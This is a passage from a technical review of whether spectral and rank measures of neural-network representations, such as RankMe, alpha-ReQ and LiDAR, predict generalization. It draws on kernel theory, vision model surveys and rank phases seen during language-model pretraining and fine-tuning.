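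The same holds for linear models on fixed features more generally. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) explain in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* that these models favor directions with large variance, and generalize better when those directions also describe the target. Researchers call this match task–model alignment. The term appears in the title of *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), which studies regression on a fixed, often infinite, set of features.

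The spectrum of a representation matrix cannot measure how well the representation aligns with the labels. Shuffling the labels among the photographs does not change the matrix, so every measure in the previous section keeps its value, but the accuracy of a probe trained on the shuffled labels drops to chance.

Nam and colleagues constructed an example in which a network concentrates on the wrong directions. They took images of handwritten digits and used the first ten pixels to encode a label, which was correct in the training images and random in the test images. They trained every layer of one four-layer network and only the last layer of another. The fully trained network relied on only ten features, which followed the planted pixels and were irrelevant to the true digit. It generalized worse than the other network, which used all its features and drew on the whole image. A network that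 had learned the ten digits properly would ideally also have ten strong features, so the spectrum would not reveal the problem.

A spectrum can still indicate how much a model loses by fitting its training data too closely. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that when the spectrum has the right shape, a model that fits the training data exactly is nearly as good as the best-tuned regularized one. This holds even if the regularized model has failed to learn the target, so the result limits the harm from overfitting but doesn't show whether the model is any good.

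### Why an exponent near 1

The theory behind α-ReQ grew out of this question about overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, including the noise, and they studied the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. They asked when such a model still predicts almost as well as possible, which they call benign overfitting.

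Their answer is that the noise does little harm if the model can spread it over many weak directions, each of which barely affects predictions. They express this with two effective ranks, computed after removing the k largest variances:

r_k = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

R_k = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

With k = 0, these are the stable rank and the participation ratio from the previous section. For n training examples, overfitting is benign when r₀ is small compared with n and removing a small number of strong directions leaves a remainder whose two ranks are both large compared with n. The theorem therefore requires a low rank overall and a high rank in the tail. Maximizing the overall rank would violate the first condition.

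Bartlett and colleagues then apply the conditions to variances of the form k^(−α) · ln(k+1)^(−β), a power law with a logarithmic correction, in infinitely many dimensions. Overfitting is benign if and only if α = 1 and β > 1. When α is below 1, the variances have no finite sum. Neither do those of the pure power law with α = 1, which are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. When α is above 1, r_k is roughly k/(α − 1), so the number of strong directions to remove grows in proportion to n and never becomes negligible relative to it.

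The result is much less restrictive in finite dimensions. There the variances can fall very quickly, as long as the number of dimensions is far larger than the number of training examples and every direction also has some extra variance that is small but not exponentially small. More importantly, the theorem requires more dimensions than examples. A probe on ImageNet typically has about 2,000 inputs and more than a million training images, so it cannot fit noisy labels exactly, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

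Agrawal and colleagues add two theorems for finite representations. One shows that the time gradient descent needs to fit N training examples grows like N^α, because it learns slowly along weak directions. With 1,000 examples, moving from α = 1 to α = 2 would multiply this time by about 1,000. The other gives an upper bound on the error on new data that depends on the share of variance beyond some cutoff direction. With 1,000 directions and a cutoff after the first 100, that share is 90% for α = 0, 31% for α = 1 and about 0.5% for α = 2.

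A large α therefore slows training, and a small α weakens the guarantee on the error, though the error itself may not be larger. Together the theorems suggest a compromise at intermediate α, which Agrawal and colleagues call a "Goldilocks" zone. The value of 1 for this zone comes from outside the two theorems: from Bartlett's infinite-dimensional result, from a simulation in which linear regression generalized best near α = 1, and from recordings of the visual cortex in mice and monkeys, where the exponent is also about 1.

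α-ReQ's target of α = 1 can conflict with RankMe. At a width of 100, a power law with α = 1 has an effective rank of 84. Flattening the spectrum would raise the rank to 100, which is an improvement by RankMe but moves α away from 1. Garrido and colleagues saw no tendency for their models to improve as α approached 1, which puts the target itself in doubt. In a summary of their work, Agrawal and colleagues describe a suitable α as necessary but not sufficient for good generalization, and Garrido and colleagues say much the same of a high rank.

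### The case for low rank

Some of the most accurate classifiers end up with the lowest rank that their task allows. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets and kept training after they had stopped making mistakes on the training data. The last-layer representations of each class shrank toward the class average. After centering, these averages became equally long and equally far apart. The final layer's weights lined up with them, so the network in effect assigned each image to the nearest class average. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

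With C classes of equal size, fully collapsed and centered representations occupy C − 1 directions with equal variance. Their effective rank is therefore exactly C − 1, which is 9 for ten classes and 999 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Variation within classes can fill more directions, but it disappears during collapse. As this variation disappeared, the networks became more accurate on test images and more robust to images altered to fool them.

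Neural collapse is therefore different from dimensional collapse, in which a network loses directions it needs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, describes neural collapse as structured and often beneficial. Papyan and colleagues observed collapse and accuracy increasing over the same epochs, but longer training could have caused both. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings where more collapse on the training data accompanied worse test performance, both on the original task and after transfer to another. Worse transfer is expected because a fully collapsed network has erased every difference within a class.

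Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that deeper networks tend toward representations with lower effective rank, and that this helps explain why very large networks generalize. They measured the entropy of the singular values of a matrix of similarities between inputs, so their numbers are not comparable with RankMe scores.

Across 4,096 random settings of the weights for networks of up to 16 layers, the effective rank fell as layers were added. This happened even in purely linear networks, where extra layers do not change which functions the network can represent. The decline persisted after training with several optimizers. Shallow linear networks that started from the low-rank weights typical of a 32-layer network still tended to end up with a higher rank than the deep ones.

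On artificial tasks where the correct answer was a linear function of high rank, deep networks struggled to fit even the training data, while shallow ones fitted it perfectly. Huh and colleagues conclude that deep networks' bias toward low rank helps when the function to be learned has low rank and can hurt when it doesn't. They expect the bias to help on natural images, because the labels usually vary in far fewer ways than the pixels.

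To test this without making a network more expressive, researchers replaced single linear layers with products of several linear layers. In a small image classifier, expanding every layer fourfold raised accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. An eightfold expansion reached 61.5%. On ImageNet, a twofold expansion raised accuracy by 1.8 points for an 8-layer network and 0.4 points for an 18-layer one, but lowered it for networks of 34 layers or more.

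If low rank had caused these gains, penalizing effective rank directly should have produced some of them. Huh and colleagues tested this on the small classifier. The penalty changed accuracy by 0.0 points on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, and by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, which is within the variation between runs. They suggest that extra layers also change how gradient descent moves through weight space, an effect the penalty does not reproduce. Low rank may therefore be mostly a by-product of whatever improved the network, but testing one penalty on one small classifier is not enough to establish this.

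Mathematical work gives stronger support for the claim that networks have a bias toward low rank than for the claim that this bias is beneficial. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023) proves that adding linear layers to a shallow network, while penalizing large weights, favors functions that depend on only a few directions of the input. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) extends the preference for low rank to residual networks, even though one might expect the shortcuts between their layers to prevent it.

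The same tendency can make a network depend too heavily on simple features. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that early in training, the features of a two-layer network cluster around a few directions, however many units the network has. It also shows that when the class depends on a combination of two features, the bias toward simple features grows stronger later in training. Features from the middle of training may therefore transfer better to new kinds of data than features from the end, and the paper's experiments support this.

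## Correlation studies in computer vision

In theory, a representation can have a high rank and be useless, or have a low rank and be excellent. Researchers have mostly used image models to study how often this happens in practice. Rank predicted accuracy fairly well when they compared runs of a single training method, but much less well when they compared finished models of many kinds.

### Choosing training settings by rank

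Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models and 11 datasets. They used five self-supervised methods: SimCLR, VICReg, two VICReg variants, and DINO. VICReg's loss has one term that pulls together the representations of two versions of a photograph, and others that keep the output units varied and uncorrelated. In DINO, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. The main models were 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs.

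For each setting, such as the learning rate, they trained models with several values and kept the model whose projector outputs had the highest rank. They compared this model with the one that had the highest ImageNet accuracy, which requires labels to find, and with the one selected using α-ReQ. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a linear probe on each selected model's backbone.

| Method and setting | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α-ReQ |
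|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| VICReg, invariance weight | 68.2 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6 | 68.2 | 59.5 |
| VICReg, weight decay | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 68.3 | 68.3 | 32.3 |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 72.3 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
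| DINO, student temperature | 72.4 | 72.4 | 66.2 |

Choosing by rank lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average and 1.4 points in the worst case. In 2023 this was a strong result for a metric that can be computed in a few minutes without labels.

But some of these rows are easy tests. SimCLR's six learning rates averaged 67.9% accuracy, so picking one at random would have done about as well as RankMe. The temperatures, which control how sharply a method concentrates on the highest similarity scores, are a harder test. SimCLR's seven temperatures averaged 65.8%, and RankMe's choice reached 67.1%. For DINO's student temperature, the rank fell from 524 to 11 as accuracy fell from 72.4% to 64.1%, so the bad values were easy to identify from rank.

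RankMe did worse in one test on the projector's outputs. When Garrido and colleagues used it to choose DINO's teacher temperature, accuracy on the datasets other than ImageNet averaged 52.6%, compared with 55.6% when they used labels to choose it. This matters little in practice because people discard the projector, and the backbones of the same two models averaged 71.8% and 71.9%.

The 32.3% for α-ReQ also exaggerates how poor its choice was. As the weight decay increased, SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.3% to 32.3%, but its accuracy on the other datasets hardly changed. The model that α-ReQ chose averaged 68.6% on them, compared with 68.8% for the label-based choice. The problem was therefore probably in how the ImageNet probe was trained rather than in the backbone. RankMe's values for these runs were all between 299 and 302, which fits this explanation. Without this row, α-ReQ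 still lost 2.8 points on average, far more than RankMe.

Food-101, one of the 11 datasets, adds no information because every run scored within 0.03 points of 75% on it, including one whose projector outputs gave only 2.6% on ImageNet. This suggests a fault in the evaluation.

### Where the highest rank was the wrong choice

VICReg's invariance weight determines how strongly the loss pulls two versions of a photograph together. The runs that varied this weight show that rank can be misleading even within one method.

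| Invariance weight | RankMe | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,938 | 64.1 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 1,945 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| 20 | 1,942 | 67.9 | 54.0 |
| 25 | 1,809 | 68.2 | 55.7 |
| 50 | 778 | 66.5 | 57.2 |

With a low weight, the network can spread its outputs over nearly all 2,048 directions without matching the two versions very well. The rank of the outputs is then close to the maximum, but less of the spread reflects what is in the photograph. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that some degenerate solutions at full rank break the correlation.

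Choosing strictly by highest rank would have given a weight of 10 and an accuracy of 66.7%. Garrido and colleagues got 67.9% because they had a rule for plateaus, where several values give practically the same rank. They chose the value at which the rank first reaches its maximum, here 20. This rule works only for settings whose values have a natural order.

The best rank also depended on the task. When Garrido and colleagues increased VICReg's covariance weight, the rank rose from 102 to 1,938. Accuracy at recognizing car models rose from 52.6% to 58.9% by the time the rank reached 1,088, then fell to 51.1% at the highest rank. ImageNet accuracy kept rising until the rank was 1,809.

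A large fall in rank can also have little effect on accuracy. Increasing the weight decay for VICReg reduced the rank from 1,822 to 975, but accuracy on the scene dataset SUN397 fell only from 68.8% to 68.4%. Accuracy in classifying car models fell by about three points. These results fit poorly with the claim that a high rank is necessary, unless "high" means only that the representation has not collapsed.

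The paper's own results justify its restriction of RankMe comparisons to runs of a single method. The best SimCLR run had a rank of 299 and an accuracy of 68.5%. A VICReg run with a rank of 1,809 reached 68.2%, and the best DINO run, with a rank of 524, reached 72.4%. Ranking these three runs by RankMe would put the VICReg run first, although it was the least accurate.

RankMe also departed from choosing the highest rank by capping the ranks of models trained on iNaturalist at 2,048. With the cap, its choice of VICReg's covariance weight gave 36.9% on iNaturalist, compared with 37.0% when choosing with iNaturalist labels and 35.6% with ImageNet labels, which someone without iNaturalist labels might use instead. For SimCLR's temperature, RankMe's choice gave 27.1%, while choosing with ImageNet labels gave the best model, at 28.6%. The cap is sensible, but the rank can't distinguish between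 models above it.

RankMe also worked reasonably well for full fine-tuning, which trains the whole network instead of only a probe. With 10% of the ImageNet labels, its choices were within 0.8 points of the best. But with 1%, its choice of SimCLR's temperature gave 30.9%, compared with 34.6% for the best model.

### α-ReQ's experiments

Agrawal and colleagues reported a strong link between accuracy and α, the slope of the spectrum. They took representations from several layers of nine pretrained networks, fitted α for each layer, and trained linear probes on two datasets, one of objects and one of indoor scenes. Deeper layers had an α closer to 1 and higher accuracy.

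In this comparison, the shape of the spectrum varies with depth. Deeper layers of an image classifier would normally recognize objects better whatever their spectrum, so depth could explain much of the correlation. The paper also reports the same correlation, −0.922, for α below 1 and for α above 1. If accuracy peaks at α = 1, it should rise with α in the first range and fall in the second, so one of the two values is probably a misprint.

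α-ReQ avoids the problem of depth by sweeping the settings of a single method, Barlow Twins. The sweeps varied the learning rate, the width of the projector and the weight of a term that discourages correlated outputs. The training loss no longer distinguished good models from bad ones, but α, the rate at which the eigenvalues of the representation's covariance decay, tracked accuracy over a wide range of settings. Computing α for ImageNet took about 4 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for a linear probe.

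The model selection procedure that Agrawal and colleagues propose still needs some labels. It uses α to make a shortlist, trains probes on the shortlisted models with labeled data, and then uses the probes' accuracies to narrow the acceptable range of α. This is a reasonable way to save computation when labels are available.

Later evidence has mostly gone against a target of α = 1. Arputharaj and colleagues found that among models with α below 1, accuracy on three datasets tended to rise as α fell further, whereas the target predicts that accuracy would fall.

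### Counting only the directions that separate photographs

LiDAR discounts directions that do not help to tell photographs apart. Let B be the covariance matrix of the photographs' average representations, and W the covariance matrix of the altered versions around those averages. LiDAR is the effective rank of

W^(−1/2) B W^(−1/2)

Along a direction shared by both matrices, this divides the variation between photographs by the variation within them. Suppose the variances between photographs along three such directions are 4, 4 and 0.1, and those within photographs are 1, 1 and 4. The total variances are 5, 5 and 4.1, so an ordinary effective rank is almost 3. The ratios are 4, 4 and 0.025, so the third direction adds very little to LiDAR, which is only about 2.04.

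*LiDAR* compares the measures on five methods, including I-JEPA and data2vec, which hide parts of an input and learn to predict the representations of those parts. The main statistic is Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A τ of 0.58 means that about 79% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. The middle column applies RankMe to altered inputs like those used in training.

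| Models | RankMe | RankMe on altered inputs | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid search | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random search | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR usually did much better than RankMe, though part of the gain came from altering the inputs. In the random search, where several settings varied at once, RankMe computed on altered inputs had the highest τ.

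That search also shows that a metric can correlate well with accuracy and still select a model much worse than the best one. The best model had an accuracy of 69.0%. Every version of RankMe selected one with 53.4%, although they all ordered more than 90% of pairs correctly. LiDAR selected models with 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on whether it used the student or the teacher network.

For VICReg, RankMe's τ fell from 0.45 after 20 epochs to 0.21 after 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.53 to 0.81. RankMe may be more useful for spotting early failures than for choosing between runs that have all trained properly. In I-JEPA, the ordinary rank rose early in training and then dropped quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank, so peak rank would have been a poor signal for when to stop training.

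LiDAR's advantage over RankMe has two qualifications. I-JEPA and data2vec have no ordinary projector, so those comparisons apply RankMe to the encoder, which is not quite the use Garrido and colleagues intended. For VICReg, LiDAR worked well only on the backbone's representations, and its correlation with accuracy could be negative on high-dimensional projector outputs. Someone without labels would have no obvious way to detect this, which weakens the case for using LiDAR in place of them.

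### A survey of 260 finished models

People choosing a model from a public repository have to compare models trained with different methods. Arputharaj and colleagues studied such comparisons with 260 vision models. They calculated each measure on the backbone's final representations and used Spearman's correlation to compare it with the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted by ridge regression. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

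| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

RankMe was a weak to moderate predictor. Intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, did better on the datasets of objects and flowers, where models with a lower dimension were more accurate. It did worse than RankMe on Places-365 (scenes) and EuroSAT (satellite images). The ImageNet results call for some caution because most of the models' training data included ImageNet.

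When Arputharaj and colleagues replaced the classifier probe with one that gave each test image the label of its nearest neighbor, RankMe's correlations rose to between 0.31 and 0.56. The correlations for intrinsic dimension stayed about the same.

The picture changes when the models are split into groups. Each range below covers the six datasets.

| Group | Models | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Intrinsic dimension |
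|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXT | 52 | 0.36 to 0.82 | −0.39 to 0.39 | −0.95 to −0.05 |
| RegNet | 63 | 0.70 to 0.94 | −0.83 to 0.12 | −0.64 to −0.25 |
| ResNet | 64 | 0.55 to 0.84 | −0.77 to 0.14 | −0.62 to 0.28 |
| Vision transformers | 55 | 0.18 to 0.65 | −0.39 to 0.11 | −0.91 to −0.06 |
| Supervised | 209 | 0.18 to 0.52 | −0.59 to −0.15 | −0.66 to −0.11 |
| Self-supervised | 32 | −0.18 to 0.62 | 0.00 to 0.61 | −0.88 to 0.28 |

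Within a single architecture, RankMe was a strong predictor of accuracy. The correlation was significant in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset, all except vision transformers on ImageNet. Correlations across all architectures were lower because architectures have different typical ranks for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that people should not use these measures to compare models with different architectures.

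Much of RankMe's success within architectures may come from width. Larger models in a family tend to have wider layers and higher accuracy, and wider layers allow higher ranks. When rank was divided by width, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive, while eight were significantly negative. If RankMe mostly identifies the larger model in a family, it adds little to what is already known from the model's size.

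The negative correlations could come from differences in model width, so they don't show that using a larger share of the available directions is harmful. Suppose a wide model has twice the units of a narrow one but only 1.8 times the rank. Its rank divided by width is then 10% lower. If the wide model is also more accurate because of its size, this ratio correlates negatively with accuracy, even if the additional directions are useful. Comparing models of equal width would be a cleaner test.

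RankMe was designed for self-supervised models, but it did surprisingly poorly on them, with a significant correlation on only two of the six datasets. This does not contradict Garrido and colleagues, who compared runs of one method and used projector outputs, whereas the survey mixed methods and used backbone representations. But it limits how far their result applies to somebody choosing a model to download.

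NE-Sum, which equals the stable rank for centered data, did better on the self-supervised models. Its correlation with accuracy was positive and significant on all six datasets, ranging from 0.37 to 0.89. With only 32 models, it is hard to tell whether this result generalizes.

Intrinsic dimension predicts accuracy better than RankMe overall, but for ResNets it had no significant correlation with accuracy on four of the six datasets. It remained a significant predictor on five datasets after Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, so model size does not fully explain its predictive power.

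### Why 52 classifiers gave a stronger result

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reports a much stronger link between dimension and accuracy across 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. He measured output effective dimension, which is the participation ratio of the final representation. Controlling for log parameter count, its correlation with accuracy was 0.75 when he computed it on CIFAR-10 images and 0.67 on ImageNet images.

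The 0.75 is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether Yadav compared the dimension on CIFAR-10 images with the models' accuracy on CIFAR-10 or with their usual ImageNet accuracy. Only a comparison with CIFAR-10 accuracy would be evidence about transfer to a new dataset. The 0.67 is therefore a better comparison for the survey's 0.22 for RankMe on ImageNet.

The layer can't explain much of the gap, because both studies used the final representation before the classifier. The controls explain some of it. Without them, Yadav's correlation on ImageNet images was 0.50. Controlling for a third variable z changes a correlation between x and y to

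(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If dimension (x) had no correlation with size (z), a correlation of 0.67 between size and accuracy (y) would be enough for controlling for size to raise the correlation between dimension and accuracy from 0.50 to 0.67. Controlling for size removes the differences in accuracy that come from size, so dimension accounts for a larger share of the differences that remain.

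The same kind of control could have the opposite effect on RankMe because RankMe can grow much faster with width than the participation ratio does. In the earlier example of a power law with α = 1, widening a layer from 100 to 5,000 units raises the effective rank about 45-fold but the participation ratio only about threefold. Width can therefore account for much of RankMe's correlation, while the participation ratio depends more on the relative sizes of the largest variances.

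Centering may matter as well. Yadav subtracts the mean representation, while the RankMe formula does not. The survey happens to include a close relative of the participation ratio without centering, called Self-Cluster. It scales every representation to length 1 and measures how far the points are from an even spread over a sphere. When there are many more inputs than units, its formula reduces to roughly

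1/(participation ratio) − 1/width

A low Self-Cluster value thus corresponds to a high uncentered participation ratio. Among supervised models, Self-Cluster had no significant correlation with accuracy on any of the six datasets. Many supervised vision transformers had values close to 1, meaning nearly all their representations pointed in the same direction. Centering would remove this common direction and might reveal large differences between the models.

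It probably isn't the whole explanation, however. NE-Sum uses the covariance matrix, so the common direction does not affect it, yet its correlation with ImageNet accuracy among the supervised models was only 0.08. But NE-Sum depends only on the largest variance's share of the total, so it could miss differences that the participation ratio detects.

The two studies also used different models. Yadav's 52 were all classifiers trained and tested on ImageNet, with accuracies from 58% to 86%. The survey included self-supervised models and tested most of its models on datasets they hadn't been trained on. A wide range of accuracies on a single task makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

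Yadav's 52 models are not independent pieces of evidence, because models from one family share a design and often a training recipe. The survey by Arputharaj and colleagues partly avoids this weakness by resampling groups of similar models together when calculating statistical significance. Controlling for the number of parameters does not remove differences between families. Newer families such as ConvNeXt have better designs and training recipes than much older ones such as VGG.

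The sign of Yadav's correlation also depended on the task. For eight text models he trained to classify sentence sentiment, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.96. The least accurate model had a dimension of 4.4 and the most accurate 1.3. A fully collapsed and centered representation of two classes needs only one direction, so a better classifier could use fewer directions. For ImageNet's thousand classes, 999 directions would be useful, and a better classifier might need more than a weaker one.

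This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit all of Yadav's results. He trained three image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in two experiments. The networks had accuracies of 94% to 95% and dimensions of about 4 in one experiment, and accuracies of 86% to 88% and dimensions of 9 to 10 in the other. The less accurate versions therefore had dimensions closer to nine, the number of directions that ten collapsed classes would occupy.

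### How spread and intrinsic dimension can move in opposite directions

Accuracy tends to rise with linear spread in Yadav's classifiers and fall with intrinsic dimension in the survey. Both findings can hold because the measures describe the cloud of activations at different scales. Effective rank and the participation ratio depend on how many straight directions the whole cloud extends along. TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbors, which usually belong to the same class if the classes are well separated.

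A network that distinguishes all thousand ImageNet classes could map each class to a small cluster, with the cluster centers equally far apart. Suppose the photographs within each cluster vary in only two ways. The centers would span 999 dimensions, so the effective rank of the centered representations would be about 999 if the clusters were small enough. The intrinsic dimension would be about 2, because a point's nearest neighbors would lie on a two-dimensional patch.

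A worse network might merge the classes into groups of ten and retain 20 kinds of variation within each group. It has only 100 centers, which span 99 directions, but each point differs from its neighbors in 20 ways. If the clusters are again small, its effective rank is about 99 and its intrinsic dimension is about 20. The better network therefore has both the higher rank and the lower intrinsic dimension.

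Removing kinds of variation within a class lowers the intrinsic dimension. Shrinking the clusters without changing their shape would not affect it, since TwoNN uses the ratio of two distances. The effect of removing variation may explain why intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy best on datasets with clear categories of objects. A scene such as a kitchen can vary in many ways that are relevant to recognizing it, and a model that removes this variation may lose useful information.

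### What finished models cannot show

Surveys of public models provide little evidence about whether RankMe can detect failed training runs. People rarely publish a model that collapsed during training, so a repository mostly contains models that have passed some quality check. RankMe could be excellent at detecting failed runs and still be poor at predicting quality among successful ones. The sweeps by Garrido and colleagues are better evidence because they deliberately included bad settings.

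Rank and accuracy may also be correlated because they have a common cause. Changing DINO's student temperature altered both, but it also altered what the student learned from each photograph. Controlling statistically for size does not rule out a common cause, because models also differ in their data, training time and loss.

Yadav tried to establish causation by changing the representations of trained networks. He added random noise to the final activations of an 18-layer network, which raised the participation ratio from 9.8 to 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The same kind of effect was stronger in a DenseNet, where accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Across three networks, the correlation between the change in dimension and the change in accuracy was −0.94, and he concluded that degraded geometry causes the loss of accuracy.

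The experiment shows that a higher participation ratio can accompany lower accuracy, the reverse of the pattern across his 52 classifiers. It doesn't isolate the effect of geometry, because noise both spreads variance over more directions and makes classes harder to tell apart. The second effect alone would be expected to lower accuracy.

Yadav also removed weak directions from the 18-layer network. Keeping the strongest 16 of 512 directions lowered the participation ratio from 9.8 to 8.8 and accuracy by only 0.04 points. The other directions therefore barely mattered for distinguishing the ten classes of CIFAR-10, though they might have mattered for another task. In both experiments, he changed the activations of a trained network, so the results do not show whether raising the rank during training would help a network learn better features.

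## Rank observed in language models during and after training

Yadav altered networks whose training had already finished. Some developers of language models publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can follow the rank from the start. In the best-documented runs, the rank falls, rises and falls again while the model keeps improving.

### Three phases of pretraining

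Li and colleagues studied checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. For each checkpoint, they computed the squared version of effective rank from the last layer's representations of the final tokens of 15,000 web passages. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the rank went through three phases.

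In the first phase, "warmup", the rank collapsed while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. The text generated in this phase was very poor. After 1,000 steps, for example, the larger OLMo-2 model continued a sentence about a ship by repeatedly calling the sky "dark".

During the second phase, "entropy-seeking", the rank grew two- to threefold while the models learned short phrases. Li and colleagues measured this learning by comparing the Pythia models with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts what came next there. Their memorization score is the Spearman correlation between the probabilities that a Pythia model and the ∞-gram model assign to the same text, and it peaked late in this phase. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of the runs found by the ∞-gram model were at most five tokens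 long.

The rank fell again in the third phase, called "compression-seeking". The memorization score leveled off or dropped slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply. Li and colleagues think answering these questions requires combining information from a longer context, but they infer this from the kind of question. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both the second and third phases.

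The same pattern appeared with different texts, sample sizes and layers. The larger OLMo-2 model's representations later seemed to expand and contract again, so longer training may add further phases.

Across the checkpoints of each of six models, the correlation between rank and SciQ accuracy was between −0.62 and −0.89. Accuracy improved both while the rank was rising and while it was falling, so the negative sign probably reflects how many checkpoints come from each phase rather than a benefit of lower rank. Training time is also a common cause, since accuracy will correlate with almost anything that changes in one direction during a run. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

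They also deleted directions from the representations and repeated the SciQ test. Pythia-1B normally answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. It answered 83.5% correctly without its 50 strongest directions, but only 31.8% with those 50 alone, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The other five models behaved similarly. This makes the compression-seeking phase harder to interpret, because the rank falls as a result of variance concentrating in the strongest directions, yet the models could do this task without them.

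### A toy model with the same phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analyzed a much simpler model with two matrices. The first turns each input into a few features, and the second turns those features into a score for every class, as a language model's unembedding matrix does for every token. The model converts the scores into probabilities and learns by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting tokens.

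Let F hold the features, with one row per input, and let W be the second matrix. The table of errors, A, contains the predicted probability of every class for every input, minus 1 for the correct class. With learning rate η, training follows

dF/dt = −η A Wᵀ and dW/dt = −η Fᵀ A

If FᵀF = WWᵀ at the start, F and W always have the same singular values, and each of these changes according to

dσᵢ/dt = η eᵢ σᵢ

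where eᵢ measures how closely the remaining errors line up with direction i. Common classes contribute more errors at the start, so the model learns them first. Strong directions also grow faster than weak ones, because the growth is proportional to σᵢ.

Proportional growth alone leaves each direction's share of the total unchanged, so it can't lower the effective rank. With two directions, the effective rank falls only if eᵢ is also larger for the stronger one.

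In the simulation, the model first separates the common classes. The representation then expands, which makes predictions for those classes more confident and raises the rank. When the rare classes begin to separate, the model has too few features to represent them in new directions, so it reuses the existing ones. The strongest direction grows fastest, which lowers the rank.

Li and colleagues removed the conditions one at a time. The rank kept growing after warmup when the classes were equally common, and also when the model had three features for four classes. Three features are enough because adding the same constant to all four scores doesn't change the probabilities. With a squared-error loss, the rank grew and quickly leveled off, and the model learned only the most common classes when some were more common than others.

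Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width of the last hidden layer. The toy model therefore offers a plausible explanation, but it simplifies a lot. Its features are linear and its inputs are orthogonal, so learning about one input has no direct effect on the predictions for another. In a language model, what is learned from one passage mostly carries over to similar passages.

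### Fine-tuning, preferences and verifiable rewards

Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an assistant built from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in three stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model's own answers that pass an automatic correctness check.

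The rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. Li and colleagues note that the DPO loss can take the form of a contrastive loss with one negative example, and that contrastive methods such as SimCLR also tend to increase the rank.

They link the rise during fine-tuning to a better fit to the tuning data and worse performance on other data. The evidence comes from a different model, the smaller OLMo-2. They fine-tuned its checkpoints on a collection of Anthropic conversations, then tested them on new conversations from that collection and on another dataset, AlpacaFarm. With longer pretraining, the loss on Anthropic's data fell, while the loss on AlpacaFarm leveled off or rose slightly.

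Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge the two copies' answers to general requests. As pretraining got longer, the win rate of the copy tuned on Anthropic's data fell from 14% to 9%.

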